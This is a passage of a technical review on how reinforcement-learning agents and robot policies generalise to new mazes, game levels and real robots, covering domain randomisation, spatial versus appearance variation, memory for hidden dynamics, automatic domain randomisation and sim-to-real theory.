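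A simple controller with no learned behaviour, which followed the A* route at a fixed speed, succeeded in 96.8% of runs at 1 metre per second. This was better than the learned policy without directions. At 2 metres per second, the controller's success rate fell to 24.9% because it could not slow down for tight turns. The learned policies could drive at up to 3 metres per second and slowed down where necessary. With directions, they reached the goal in about half the time that the simple controller needed at 1 metre per second. Learning thus improved how the robot drove along the route that A* provided.

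Without further training, the combined policy drove a real wheeled robot through an arena cluttered with tables, traffic cones, containers and footballs. A maze-like course produced failures similar to those in simulation. The sparse specialist drove straight at the goal and hit the dividing wall. The combined policy entered a dead end, came out, entered the same one again and never reached the goal. The policy with memory entered that dead end once, briefly explored another and then drove to the goal. Jestel and colleagues describe individual runs and give no success rates, so the trials illustrate the simulated results but do not measure how reliably those results transfer to a real robot.

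### Generated levels and human-designed levels

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) found that agents could do well on new levels from the generator they had trained on and badly on other levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, they wrote level generators for simple versions of four arcade games, trained agents with a new level in every episode, and tested them on new generated levels and on five levels designed by people.

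The generators had a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty. Others started at 0, and their difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The table shows average scores in *Zelda*, where the player has to find a key and reach a door while avoiding or killing enemies. "Human-designed level 5" was new to every agent in the table.

| Training levels in *Zelda* | Hard generated levels | Human-designed level 5 |
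|---|---|---|
| One human-designed level | 0.51 | −0.58 |
| Four human-designed levels | 2.37 | 1.91 |
| Generated, always hard | 3.56 | −0.62 |
| Generated, rising difficulty | 4.28 | 0.96 |
| None (random play) | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Highest possible score | 6.87 | 8.00 |

The agent trained on a single level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level, but did worse than random play on the fifth human-designed level. Training on generated levels gave the best results on new generated levels, but training on four human-designed levels worked better on the fifth than training on an endless supply of generated ones. This is weak evidence, because the comparison involves only one test level and four training runs per method, but it suggests that the training levels' similarity to the test level can matter more than their number.

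The same pattern was more extreme in *Frogs*, where the player crosses roads and rivers. Agents trained on hard levels from the start learned nothing. Agents trained on gradually harder levels won 57% of hard generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. In *Solarfox*, by contrast, agents trained on hard generated levels did about equally well on generated and human-designed levels.

Some of these agents failed to transfer even though, by Justesen and colleagues' estimate, their generators could produce about 10⁸ different levels per game at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty. The agents could train on new levels indefinitely without meeting the kinds of arrangement that human designers had used.

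### Capture the flag on random maps

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used random layouts in a much more complex game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, they trained agents to play capture the flag in a version of the 3D shooting game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it back to their own base. Each agent sees only what is in front of it, so it has to explore the map and remember where things are.

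Each indoor game took place in a newly generated maze of rooms and corridors. The generator placed rooms of random sizes, filled the space between them with corridors, removed dead ends and made the two halves of the map match so that neither team had an advantage. It then rotated the map at random so that agents could not use the sky to find their way. Outdoor games used 1,000 maps generated in advance, and the researchers kept ten of these for testing.

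The researchers trained 30 agents with and against one another for about 450,000 games. On new indoor maps, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. The agents also coped with map and team sizes they had not seen in training.

The agents' success against people partly reflects their more accurate aim and faster reactions, so it is not a pure measure of how well they handled new layouts. A version of the game without opponents is more informative. In it, pairs of trained agents captured an average of 37 flags per match on unseen maps, compared with 14 for the game's built-in computer players, which had access to the full map.

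Two professional game testers also looked for weaknesses in the agents. After six hours of practice on one fixed map that the agents had not trained on, the testers could win consistently. They did this by drawing maps, studying the agents' preferred routes and planning ways around them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games because, like agents trained on a single level, they had come to rely on details of one map.

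Jaderberg and colleagues then examined what the agents' networks represented. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag, and asked each about five moments in the past, present and future, which made 200 features. For each feature, they trained a linear classifier to predict the answer from the network's internal activity.

The classifiers could detect many of these features, such as whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases. Given one moment when this was true and one when it was false, the classifier scored the true one higher 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a simpler kind of agent, the figure was 70%. Some individual neurons were also highly selective, including one that was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

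An agent needs features like these when the map keeps changing, because they describe the state of the game rather than where things are on a particular map. But some of this information, including the status of the flags, also appeared on the agent's screen, so a neuron that tracks a flag is not necessarily evidence that the agent understands the layout.

The agents' use of memory is more relevant. In a new indoor map, the trained agent first recalled its own recent path. Once it had found the entrances to both bases, it mostly recalled what it had seen there. The entrances were in different places on each map, so the agent must have learned to identify useful places from what it saw during the game.

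Although the layout was random, the maps' colours were reliable signs of where the agent was. The red team's base was always red, the blue team's was blue, empty rooms were grey and narrow corridors were yellow. The experiment does not show how well the agents would have done without these colours. It also included no agents trained on a fixed map, so it cannot show how much of the agents' ability came from the random layouts rather than from other factors, such as their design. Simpler agents also trained on random maps, but their features were less informative.

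### A video model in unfamiliar mazes

More recent work has tested whether a video generator can solve mazes. The model receives a picture of a maze and produces a video of a ball moving from the start to the goal. In *Reasoning via Video*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 7,920 mazes and trained a model to imitate videos of correct solutions. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained that model further with reinforcement learning.

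The mazes came in five types. Regular mazes have grid corridors, irregular mazes have curved paths, and 3D mazes have several heights. Trapfield replaces walls with areas to avoid, and in Sokoban the agent has to push a box. The researchers trained a separate model for each type, and each model's mazes varied in layout but shared one set of textures.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model made eight videos for each maze. A program tracked the ball and calculated a reward:

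R = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × precision + 0.2 × fidelity

Exact match is 1 if the ball follows the whole shortest path and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of the path that the ball completes before its first mistake. Fidelity measures how well the video preserves the maze, so that the model gains nothing by erasing a wall. If the ball takes six correct steps out of ten before going wrong, and fidelity is 0.95, the reward is 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.49. A perfect path with the same fidelity would earn 0.99. Training favours videos that earn more than the average of the eight, so the model is not penalised for getting a difficult maze.

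The table shows how often models trained only on easy mazes found the exact shortest path in new mazes.

| Maze type | Imitation only, easy | Imitation only, hard | Wan-R1, easy | Wan-R1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 29.2% |
| Irregular | 83.3% | 54.2% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Trapfield | 62.5% | 12.5% | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| 3D | 41.7% | 4.2% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% |

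Wan-R1 did much better than the imitation model on hard Trapfield and 3D mazes, but worse on hard irregular ones. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each is based on only 24 mazes.

Hard mazes require longer paths, which makes an exact match less likely even if the model is equally accurate at every step. But this explains only part of the drop in regular mazes. If errors at different steps were independent, a path twice as long would reduce the exact-match rate from 87.5% to 0.875², or 77%. A drop to 29.2% would require a path about nine times as long. Wan and colleagues made mazes harder partly by enlarging them, for example from 5 × 5 to 7 × 7, which only about doubles the number of squares. They also added branches and obstacles, so the model probably made more mistakes per step.

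Almost nothing transferred to new maze types. The version of Wan-R1 trained on 3D mazes found the exact path in 94.4% of 3D mazes, 6.9% of irregular mazes and no regular or Sokoban mazes. The version trained on Trapfield found no exact paths in regular, irregular or 3D mazes.

Transfer looks much better by a looser measure, with the Trapfield version getting the ball to the goal in 73.6% of 3D mazes. But this measure checks only where the ball ends up, so runs with detours or illegal moves can still count as successes. Wan and colleagues had seen generated balls break through walls or disappear and reappear elsewhere. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves transfer between maze types, but the exact-match scores give this little support.

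The researchers also tested the models with two new sets of textures.

| Maze type | Imitation only, training textures | Imitation only, new textures | Wan-R1, training textures | Wan-R1, new textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3% | 1.4% and 23.6% | 61.1% | 31.9% |
| Irregular | 56.9% | 22.2% and 15.3% | 47.9% | 12.3% |
| 3D | 65.3% | 43.1% and 50.0% | 94.4% | 79.2% |
| Trapfield | 38.9% | 9.7% and 0.0% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
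| Sokoban | 4.2% | 0.0% and 1.4% | 30.6% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the model attend to the maze's structure instead of its appearance. The results for regular and 3D mazes fit this explanation, but those for Trapfield, where Wan-R1 went from solving nine mazes in ten to solving none, do not. Perhaps the model recognised traps by their texture, since Trapfield has no walls to show where the ball can go. In every maze type, Wan-R1's published scores are also identical for both new sets of textures, which would be unlikely if they came from separate tests.

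The failures with new textures are unsurprising because only the layout varied in training. The study did not vary the number of training layouts, so it cannot show how much the variety of layouts contributed to the successes.

### Steering and planning

Rules for dealing with nearby walls and openings transfer best. The graph specialist in Jestel and colleagues' experiment trained only in corridors but succeeded on 93.6% of sparse maps and 80.4% of tile-based ones. However, these rules still depend on the shapes an agent has practised with. It collided in 29.0% of mazes, where the passages have tight right-angled turns instead of irregular bends.

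The ability to plan long routes transfers less well, and training on more maps may not be enough to teach it. The combined policy trained on mazes throughout but still failed in almost a quarter of new ones. Directions from a planner nearly eliminated these failures, and memory reduced them. If an agent keeps returning to the same dead end, its designer should consider changing what it can remember or what information it receives, as well as adding mazes.

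If the agent fails because a structure is new to it, the designer needs a generator that can produce that structure. Deitke and colleagues' robots had a similar problem moving from generated houses to scans of real houses.

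## In robotics, does varying appearance or spatial arrangement matter more?

When a robot moves from a simulator to a real room, surfaces and lighting look different, and the camera, table and objects are in slightly different places. Two early experiments with deep networks showed that random textures mattered a lot. In more recent experiments, which used realistic images, varying the camera position or table height has usually helped more. Which matters more depends on which differences between simulator and reality remain, and on how often the simulator draws new random values.

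### Random textures for a drone and a robot arm

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a drone to fly through corridors without real images, using nine simulated corridors with random wall textures, lights and furniture. From one camera image, the network rated 1,681 possible flight directions. It first learned to predict whether each direction was clear for 1 metre, and reinforcement learning then improved these ratings. The simulator placed the drone at a random point, tried every direction and recorded the reward over the next five steps. The reward was higher further from obstacles and zero after a collision.

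In a real building with corridors about 3 metres wide, the drone flew 164 metres with six collisions. A drone given only the first stage of training flew 162 metres with 13 collisions. In narrower corridors with shiny walls, the fully trained drone had four collisions in 55 metres, and the other had seven in 53 metres.

Both networks had trained on random textures, so these flights do not show whether the textures helped. Sadeghi and Levine tested that separately by comparing how well networks found open space in 620 real images. A network trained on nine corridors with random textures and lighting did better than networks trained on three or nine corridors with a fixed appearance, and better than one trained on a realistic 3D scan of a building that appeared in the test images. Nine corridors are too few to show what varied layouts could achieve, but varying the textures clearly helped.

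In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks on simulated images to locate an object on a table. Each image had new object positions, lights and camera settings, and every surface had a random plain colour, gradient or checked pattern. In 480 real images, the average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot arm that used the networks' estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

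The researchers then removed parts of the variation. The table gives the average error in centimetres.

| Training images | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full variation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Tobin and colleagues also trained networks on 10,000 images with different numbers of textures. Accuracy fell significantly with fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000, so they concluded that varied textures matter more than varied object positions when data are scarce. But even the 1,000 images contained 1,000 arrangements of objects, and they did not test a fixed arrangement.

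### Five tasks for two robot arms

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of variation more directly. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model (a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements). The robot had to press a bell, put a cup on a coaster, hit a block with a hammer, stack two bowls, or pick up two bottles at once.

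The researchers varied five factors in simulation:

- *Background:* textures for the walls and table, from a library of 11,000.
- *Lighting:* the colour, type, brightness and position of the lights.
- *Distractors:* irrelevant objects on the table.
- *Camera position:* shifts of up to 1 cm.
- *Table height:* up to 3 cm higher or lower.

They class the first three as appearance and the last two as spatial. For each task and training condition, a policy learned from 100 simulated demonstrations, each with new values, and then controlled a real robot without further training. Each policy had 260 real trials, or 520 for the cup task. These included a standard scene and scenes with new backgrounds, lighting, distractors or objects. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, with the average of the five tasks in the last column.

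| Factors varied in training | Bell | Cup | Hammer | Bowls | Bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Distractors | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 31.5 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Background | 11.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Camera | 23.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| Table height | 36.9 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 49.6 | 15.4 | 26.6 |
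| Height, camera, distractors | 40.0 | 26.3 | 6.5 | 52.7 | 16.5 | 28.4 |
| Height, camera, lighting | 44.2 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 54.6 | 20.0 | 30.8 |
| Height, camera, background | 47.7 | 33.5 | 8.5 | 60.0 | 21.2 | 34.2 |
| All five | 49.7 | 41.0 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 37.8 |

Varying table height improved transfer most on average, followed by varying camera position. Jin and colleagues therefore conclude that spatial variation contributes most to transfer. The effect is surprisingly large, given that the spatial changes were only a few centimetres.

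Appearance played a larger role when factors were combined. Adding camera shifts and distractors to table height raised the average success rate by 1.8 points, and adding background and lighting to those three raised it by another 9.4. The researchers did not test height and camera together without an appearance factor, or the appearance factors together without a spatial one, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of appearance and spatial arrangement. The published data also contain an error. For the three partial combinations, the detailed trial counts for the bell task are identical to those for the bottle task and don't match the success rates in the table. However, the 9-point gain also appears in the average of the other four tasks.

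In the standard scene, with a plain white background and familiar objects, policies trained without variation succeeded in only 14 of 120 trials. Policies trained with only the background varied succeeded in 28, and those trained with only the table height varied succeeded in 50. Even in tests with new backgrounds, varying the table height led to 87 successes in 360 trials, compared with 61 for varying the background, so an unfamiliar background was not the main obstacle. Spatial variation may have helped so much because the real table and camera were not quite where the simulator had placed them, and a policy trained on one exact arrangement could not cope with the difference.

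### Realistic images leave less for random textures to do

Jin and colleagues obtained this ranking with realistic images, rendered by simulating how light travels around a scene. When they varied all five factors but used the simplest images, average success fell from 37.8% to 15.2%, a loss larger than the gain from any single factor. Appearance therefore mattered a great deal, but using realistic images had already solved much of the problem before any randomisation.

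The simulators of 2016 and 2017 produced much cruder images, so random textures had to compensate for a larger difference from real images. OpenVLA-OFT also starts with visual layers pretrained on large collections of images, which probably makes it less sensitive to new surfaces than a network trained in only one simulator.

### Imitation and reinforcement

The policies in the main comparison learned by imitation. They were trained to match demonstrated movements as closely as possible, without feedback on whether their own movements succeeded. A reinforcement-learning agent gets that feedback, so it can learn to correct its mistakes even in an unchanging scene.

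In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues added reinforcement learning to an imitation policy.

| Training | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Imitation, no variation | 5.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement without variation | 33.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with variation | 42.8% |

Reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised success by almost 28 points, more than varying any single factor did for imitation learning. Adding variation raised it by another 9 points. The researchers did not vary the factors separately in this experiment, so the results do not show whether spatial variation also matters most for reinforcement learning. It might matter less, because the agent already produces varied movements by trial and error.

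### Every frame or every episode

Jin and colleagues also compared drawing new values once per episode with drawing them at every simulation step, which they call frame-wise randomisation. The table gives average success on the real robot.

| Factor | New values every episode | New values every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

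Changing the camera position or background every frame instead of every episode helped, but doing the same with lighting made little difference. The ranking of these factors also depends on how often each one changes, since a background that changed every frame worked as well as a camera position that changed every episode.

Jakobi wanted the kind of variation to change between trials because a controller could come to depend on noise that was always present, as one light-seeking robot did. That concern does not seem to apply here, because Jin and colleagues' policies choose their movements from the current image and so cannot detect that the background is flickering. They also learn to copy movements from finished demonstrations, which a new background does not alter. The researchers kept table height and distractors fixed within each episode, because changing them could make the demonstrated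 movement wrong.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formula that helps to explain the benefit. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as the position of a cup, and irrelevant ones e, such as the table's texture. Training minimises the average loss

E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ ℓ(o(x, e), y) ]

where y is the correct answer, here the demonstrated movement, and ℓ is the error in the network's prediction. If y is independent of e, this encourages the network to ignore e.

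In a small dataset, however, the background can be correlated with an object's position by accident. If each of 100 demonstrations has its own background, a particular wood grain appears with the cup in only one place, and the network can use the grain to predict the movement. Changing the background every frame removes this correlation.

Changing the textures at every step also increases the number of backgrounds. A cup demonstration lasts about 174 steps, so 100 demonstrations can include up to 17,400 combinations of wall and table textures instead of 100. Tobin and colleagues had found that accuracy suffered with fewer than 1,000 textures. The benefit may therefore come from seeing more backgrounds rather than from changing them quickly. Researchers could separate the two effects by reusing the same 100 backgrounds in a random order within each episode, but Jin and colleagues did not test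 this.

### Do other studies agree?

Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, found a similar ranking for imitation learning. Their robot learned from a few demonstrations of its own task and a larger dataset that differed from those demonstrations in one respect. They widened the variation in the larger dataset one factor at a time. The table shows success rates in simulation.

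| What differed | Little variation | More camera positions | More object textures | More table textures | More object positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 43% | 90% | 43% | 43% | 30% |
| Object texture | 93% | 97% | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Table texture | 67% | 80% | 63% | 83% | 70% |
| Object positions | 27% | 47% | 33% | 27% | 57% |

More camera positions helped in every row of the results. More object textures helped very little, partly because success with unfamiliar object textures was already 93%. But when the table's texture differed, varying table textures helped most, so varying appearance can still be the best remedy for an appearance problem. Saxena and colleagues report that tests on a real robot supported their conclusions.

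In *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model on 630,000 simulated demonstrations. They found that for the model to transfer to a real robot, the simulation had to match reality only roughly in background, lighting and textures, but closely in camera view and in the way the robot's joints move. This fits the idea that small errors in position caused many of the failures in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

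A policy's weaknesses can also show which kind of variation its training lacked. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on simulated tasks, changing one factor at a time. On average, success fell by 62 points with a new camera view and 60 with a new starting pose for the robot, compared with 30 for lighting and 23 for background. But changes to the object layout, which are also spatial, reduced success by only 30 points, the same as lighting. The averages also depend on the size of each change. Some camera views moved by tens of degrees, far more than the 1 cm shifts in Jin and colleagues' training.

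Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. The next table compares its success rates on their benchmark with those of two newer models. MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), represents movements relative to what the robot sees instead of in fixed coordinates. The other model, from *ΔWAM* (2026), was trained only on the benchmark's original demonstrations.

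| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Object layout | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.6% | 21.7% | 68.7% | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | 92.8% | 30.3% | 77.6% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| MCF-Proto | 69.7% | 66.0% | 82.1% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% | 86.8% | 94.1% |

All four models cope well with new lighting and backgrounds, but they struggle with different spatial changes. Another recent model, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lost less than 2 points with new lighting or backgrounds, 21 with new layouts and 79 with new camera views. Knowing that a change is spatial is therefore not enough to predict whether a robot will handle it.

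The wider evidence on transfer is weaker than these detailed rankings suggest. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, reviewed 232 works and graded one main claim from each of 185 papers. In 145 of these papers, the comparison isolated the effect of what the robot had transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replications, and they note that researchers still choose the ranges of variation largely by trial and error. This matters here because a wider range can change the ranking.

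The review includes other ways to handle appearance. One system, trained without any real data, converted randomised images into a standard style before the robot acted on them, and 70% of its real grasps succeeded. Another used realistic reconstructions of real scenes and succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real images. Neither result measures what spatial variation would have added.

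### Does spatial variation break memorised movements?

Spatial variation may rank higher because it stops a robot from repeating memorised movements, while appearance variation only removes visual shortcuts. A robot that has always seen its cup in one place could learn to reach for that place without looking for the cup. It would then fail if the cup moved, but not if the table changed colour.

Fei and colleagues found that robots do memorise in this way. Adding irrelevant objects to the scene barely affected several models, but moving the target object greatly reduced success. When the researchers changed some instructions to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

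However, this explanation does not account for the benefit of varying the camera. Moving the camera changes the picture but not the joint movements the robot has to make, yet camera variation almost tripled average success in Jin and colleagues' experiment. With a new camera position every frame, success reached 26.7%, about the same as with a new table height every episode, which does require new movements. Camera variation seems to keep the robot from relying on a different shortcut, a fixed link between where an object appears in the picture and how the arm should move.

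Varied training does not reliably stop robots from repeating memorised movements either. In Fei and colleagues' experiment, it raised success by 37 points with new camera views, which don't change the movement required, but by only 9 points with new starting poses, which do. Even without varied demonstrations, ΔWAM handled new starting poses far better, so a model's design can matter more than the variety of its training data.

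Tobin and colleagues' results support the other half of the explanation, that random textures remove visual shortcuts. Their networks only estimated an object's position, and separate planning software moved the arm, so the networks had no movements to memorise. The number of textures still had a large effect on the accuracy of those estimates.

But visual and spatial shortcuts can overlap. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) points out that if a robot is always in the same place relative to the table and floor, its policy can infer where the camera is from their appearance. The researchers prevent this in some tests by moving the robot on the table and the table on the floor. Random textures might also make such landmarks less useful, in which case varying appearance would disrupt a spatial shortcut.

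## What happens when the randomised property is hidden from the agent?

An agent can ignore a wall's colour, but its best action depends on mass, friction and delay, which it usually can't see. A robot has to push a heavy box harder than a light one, and it has to start braking sooner if its motors respond late. By the bisimulation test, these properties are part of the task, like the sticky red paint in the mouse's maze, except that no colour marks them.

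Two pucks can look identical but slide different distances, so the agent can no longer learn everything that matters from a single observation. It must either use one cautious policy for every value of the hidden property or infer the value as it acts.

### What one test push is worth

In a made-up example, a robot has to push a puck onto a mark ten times per episode. Someone returns the puck to the start after each push, so the robot always sees the same scene. The table is slippery in half the episodes and rough in the other half, but looks the same in both. A gentle push earns 1 point on the slippery table and nothing on the rough one, while a hard push earns the reverse. A medium push goes slightly too far on the slippery table and stops slightly short on the rough one, earning 0.6 either way.

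| Policy | Slippery table | Rough table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always medium | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium first, then the right push | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Knows the friction in advance | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without memory, the robot can do no better than a medium push every time, which loses 0.4 points per push, or 40 points in an episode of 100 pushes. A robot with memory loses 0.4 points on the first push and nothing after that, because the first push shows which table it has.

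Caution sacrifices less reward when one action works well for every value of the hidden property. If the medium push earned 0.99, memory would add almost nothing. Some training methods favour caution by focusing on the environments where the agent does worst. He and Xu conclude that this helps when the real system is unknown and failure would be serious, but reduces performance unnecessarily otherwise.

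### Pushing a real puck

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a random spot on a table, then ran the policy on a real arm. They randomised 95 parameters in the simulator and did little to match it to the real arm. Most parameters kept the same value throughout an episode of about four seconds, but the time between actions and the sensor noise changed at every step. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default value, and the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5.

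The policy does not receive the values of the randomised parameters. Earlier researchers had trained a separate module to estimate them from recent experience, but this requires the designer to choose in advance which parameters to estimate. Peng and colleagues instead gave the policy a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of memory layer. At each step, the LSTM combines the current state and the previous action with what it has stored, and training determines what it keeps.

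The critic needs different treatment because, as Danesh and colleagues note, a critic trained under random physics learns roughly the average value of each action over all the settings. A push that is excellent for a light puck and useless for a heavy one would get a mediocre value. Peng and colleagues gave their critic the true parameters, which are available in simulation. The real robot doesn't need them, because the critic is used only during training.

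| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised training, LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised training, last eight steps as extra input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised training, current state only | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Fixed physics, current state only | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation made the biggest difference, raising success on the real arm from 0% to 67% even without memory. A memoryless policy can do fairly well here because it observes where the puck has gone and can push again. The LSTM succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, 22 points better than the memoryless policy's 8 of 12, but with so few trials chance may explain part of the difference. The eight extra steps helped little on the real arm, perhaps because they cover only about a third of a second and may not include the last time the arm touched the puck.

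The researchers also trained LSTM policies with one property held fixed. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, to 48% with fixed puck friction, to 29% with a fixed time between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise. Varying the time between actions and adding sensor noise therefore mattered most, although a designer might think of mass and friction first.

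The original LSTM policy still succeeded 91% of the time after Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid. This shows that the policy could handle unfamiliar friction, but it doesn't show how the policy did so. The researchers did not examine whether the policy's memory contained an estimate of friction.

### A hand that solves a Rubik's cube

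Peng and colleagues set their ranges by hand, but Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated this step in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained a policy for a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, using about 13,000 years of experience, and the hand solved a real Rubik's cube. Standard software worked out the sequence of moves, so the policy only had to carry them out without dropping the cube.

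Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit and adjusts these during training:

1. At the start, both limits equal the value that the researchers measured on the real robot, so there is only one environment.
2. In some episodes, the program sets one randomly chosen parameter to its lower or upper limit. It draws the others from their current ranges and records how many goals the policy achieves.
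3. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average reaches a high threshold, the program moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average falls to a low threshold, it moves the limit inwards.
4. In all other episodes, the program draws every parameter from its current range, and the policy trains as usual.

A range therefore grows only when the policy can handle the values at its edge. The researchers tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to one orientation after another. They gave each policy ten trials on the real hand and counted successes in a row, up to 50. They measured the width of the ranges as an average logarithm, which the table converts into a typical width relative to the narrowest set.

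| Training ranges | Typical width | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | At most 1.7 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, after 0.6 days | 1.0 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, after 4.4 days | 2.1 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, after 13.8 days | 2.7 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, larger run | 3.3 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, largest run | 3.6 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-chosen ranges and ADR after 13.8 days, because these policies had the same network, settings and training time. The ADR policy achieved about five times as many successes on the real hand. The policy trained on hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, but the simulated test used those same ranges. In the other rows, policies with wider ranges also trained for longer or with more computing power, so width alone may not explain their improvement.

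Widening the ranges gradually also made learning faster. When the researchers trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges taken from ADR, those trained on wider ranges took longer to learn.

Akkaya and colleagues attribute the transfer to what they call emergent meta-learning. A network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every environment in a huge range, so it has to learn a general way of adjusting to the one it is in. The policy's weights do not change during a test, so any adjustment must happen in its LSTM memory. The researchers report "clear signs" of meta-learning there. The block results are only indirect evidence for it, because the hand-chosen and ADR policies both had a memory.

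Later systems infer the hidden property explicitly. He and Xu describe rapid motor adaptation, in which a module estimates a summary of the robot's physical conditions from its recent states. This allowed a real four-legged robot to adapt within a fraction of a second. Another policy, which received a history of its observations and actions, enabled a humanoid to walk outdoors and handle disturbances without any change to the policy's weights.

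### When randomised training comes close to the best policy

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analysed how much return a policy trained with domain randomisation loses on the real system. In their model, the simulator can produce M environments with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. It selects one at random for each episode, and the agent does not observe which. They call this a latent MDP, which is a POMDP whose hidden part is the identity of the environment. Even unlimited training cannot reveal that identity at the start of an episode, whereas training on more levels can reduce the uncertainty that comes from having trained on too few.

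The theory needs three basic assumptions:

- The real system is one of the simulator's environments.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies that can use the whole history of the episode.
- In every environment, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

The last assumption rules out mistakes that the agent cannot undo. Without it, a single test could ruin the rest of the episode, for instance by pushing the puck off the table, and the loss can grow in proportion to the episode length H.

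The sim-to-real gap is the best possible return on the real system minus the return of the randomised policy. Apart from constant factors, Chen and colleagues prove these upper limits:

| Environments | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| M environments, clearly different | D·M³·log(MH)·log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M environments, some perhaps nearly identical | D·√(M³·H·log(MH)) |

S is the number of states. "Clearly different" means that any two environments have at least one state and action where the probabilities of the next state differ by a total of at least δ. The first limit grows with the cube of log H and the second roughly with √H, so the loss per step shrinks faster under the first as H increases.

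The proof bounds the loss of the best randomised policy without describing what that policy does. Suppose we can write a policy that loses at most C in every environment, for example by testing first and then acting. The best randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any one of the M environments is at most M·C. With the two tables, the policy that starts with a medium push loses 0.4 points on each, so the best randomised policy can lose at most 0.8 on either.

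A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the puck's movements are noisy and each wrong push scores Δ points less than the right one. The robot needs about 1/Δ² pushes to find out which push is right, and loses about 1/Δ points in the process. If it never finds out, it loses at most ΔH points over H pushes. The worst case is Δ = 1/√H, where both amounts equal √H. With 10,000 pushes, that is a loss of about 100 points, or 1%. Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. A policy without memory may do much worse, because it cannot identify the environment and can keep losing the same amount at every step.

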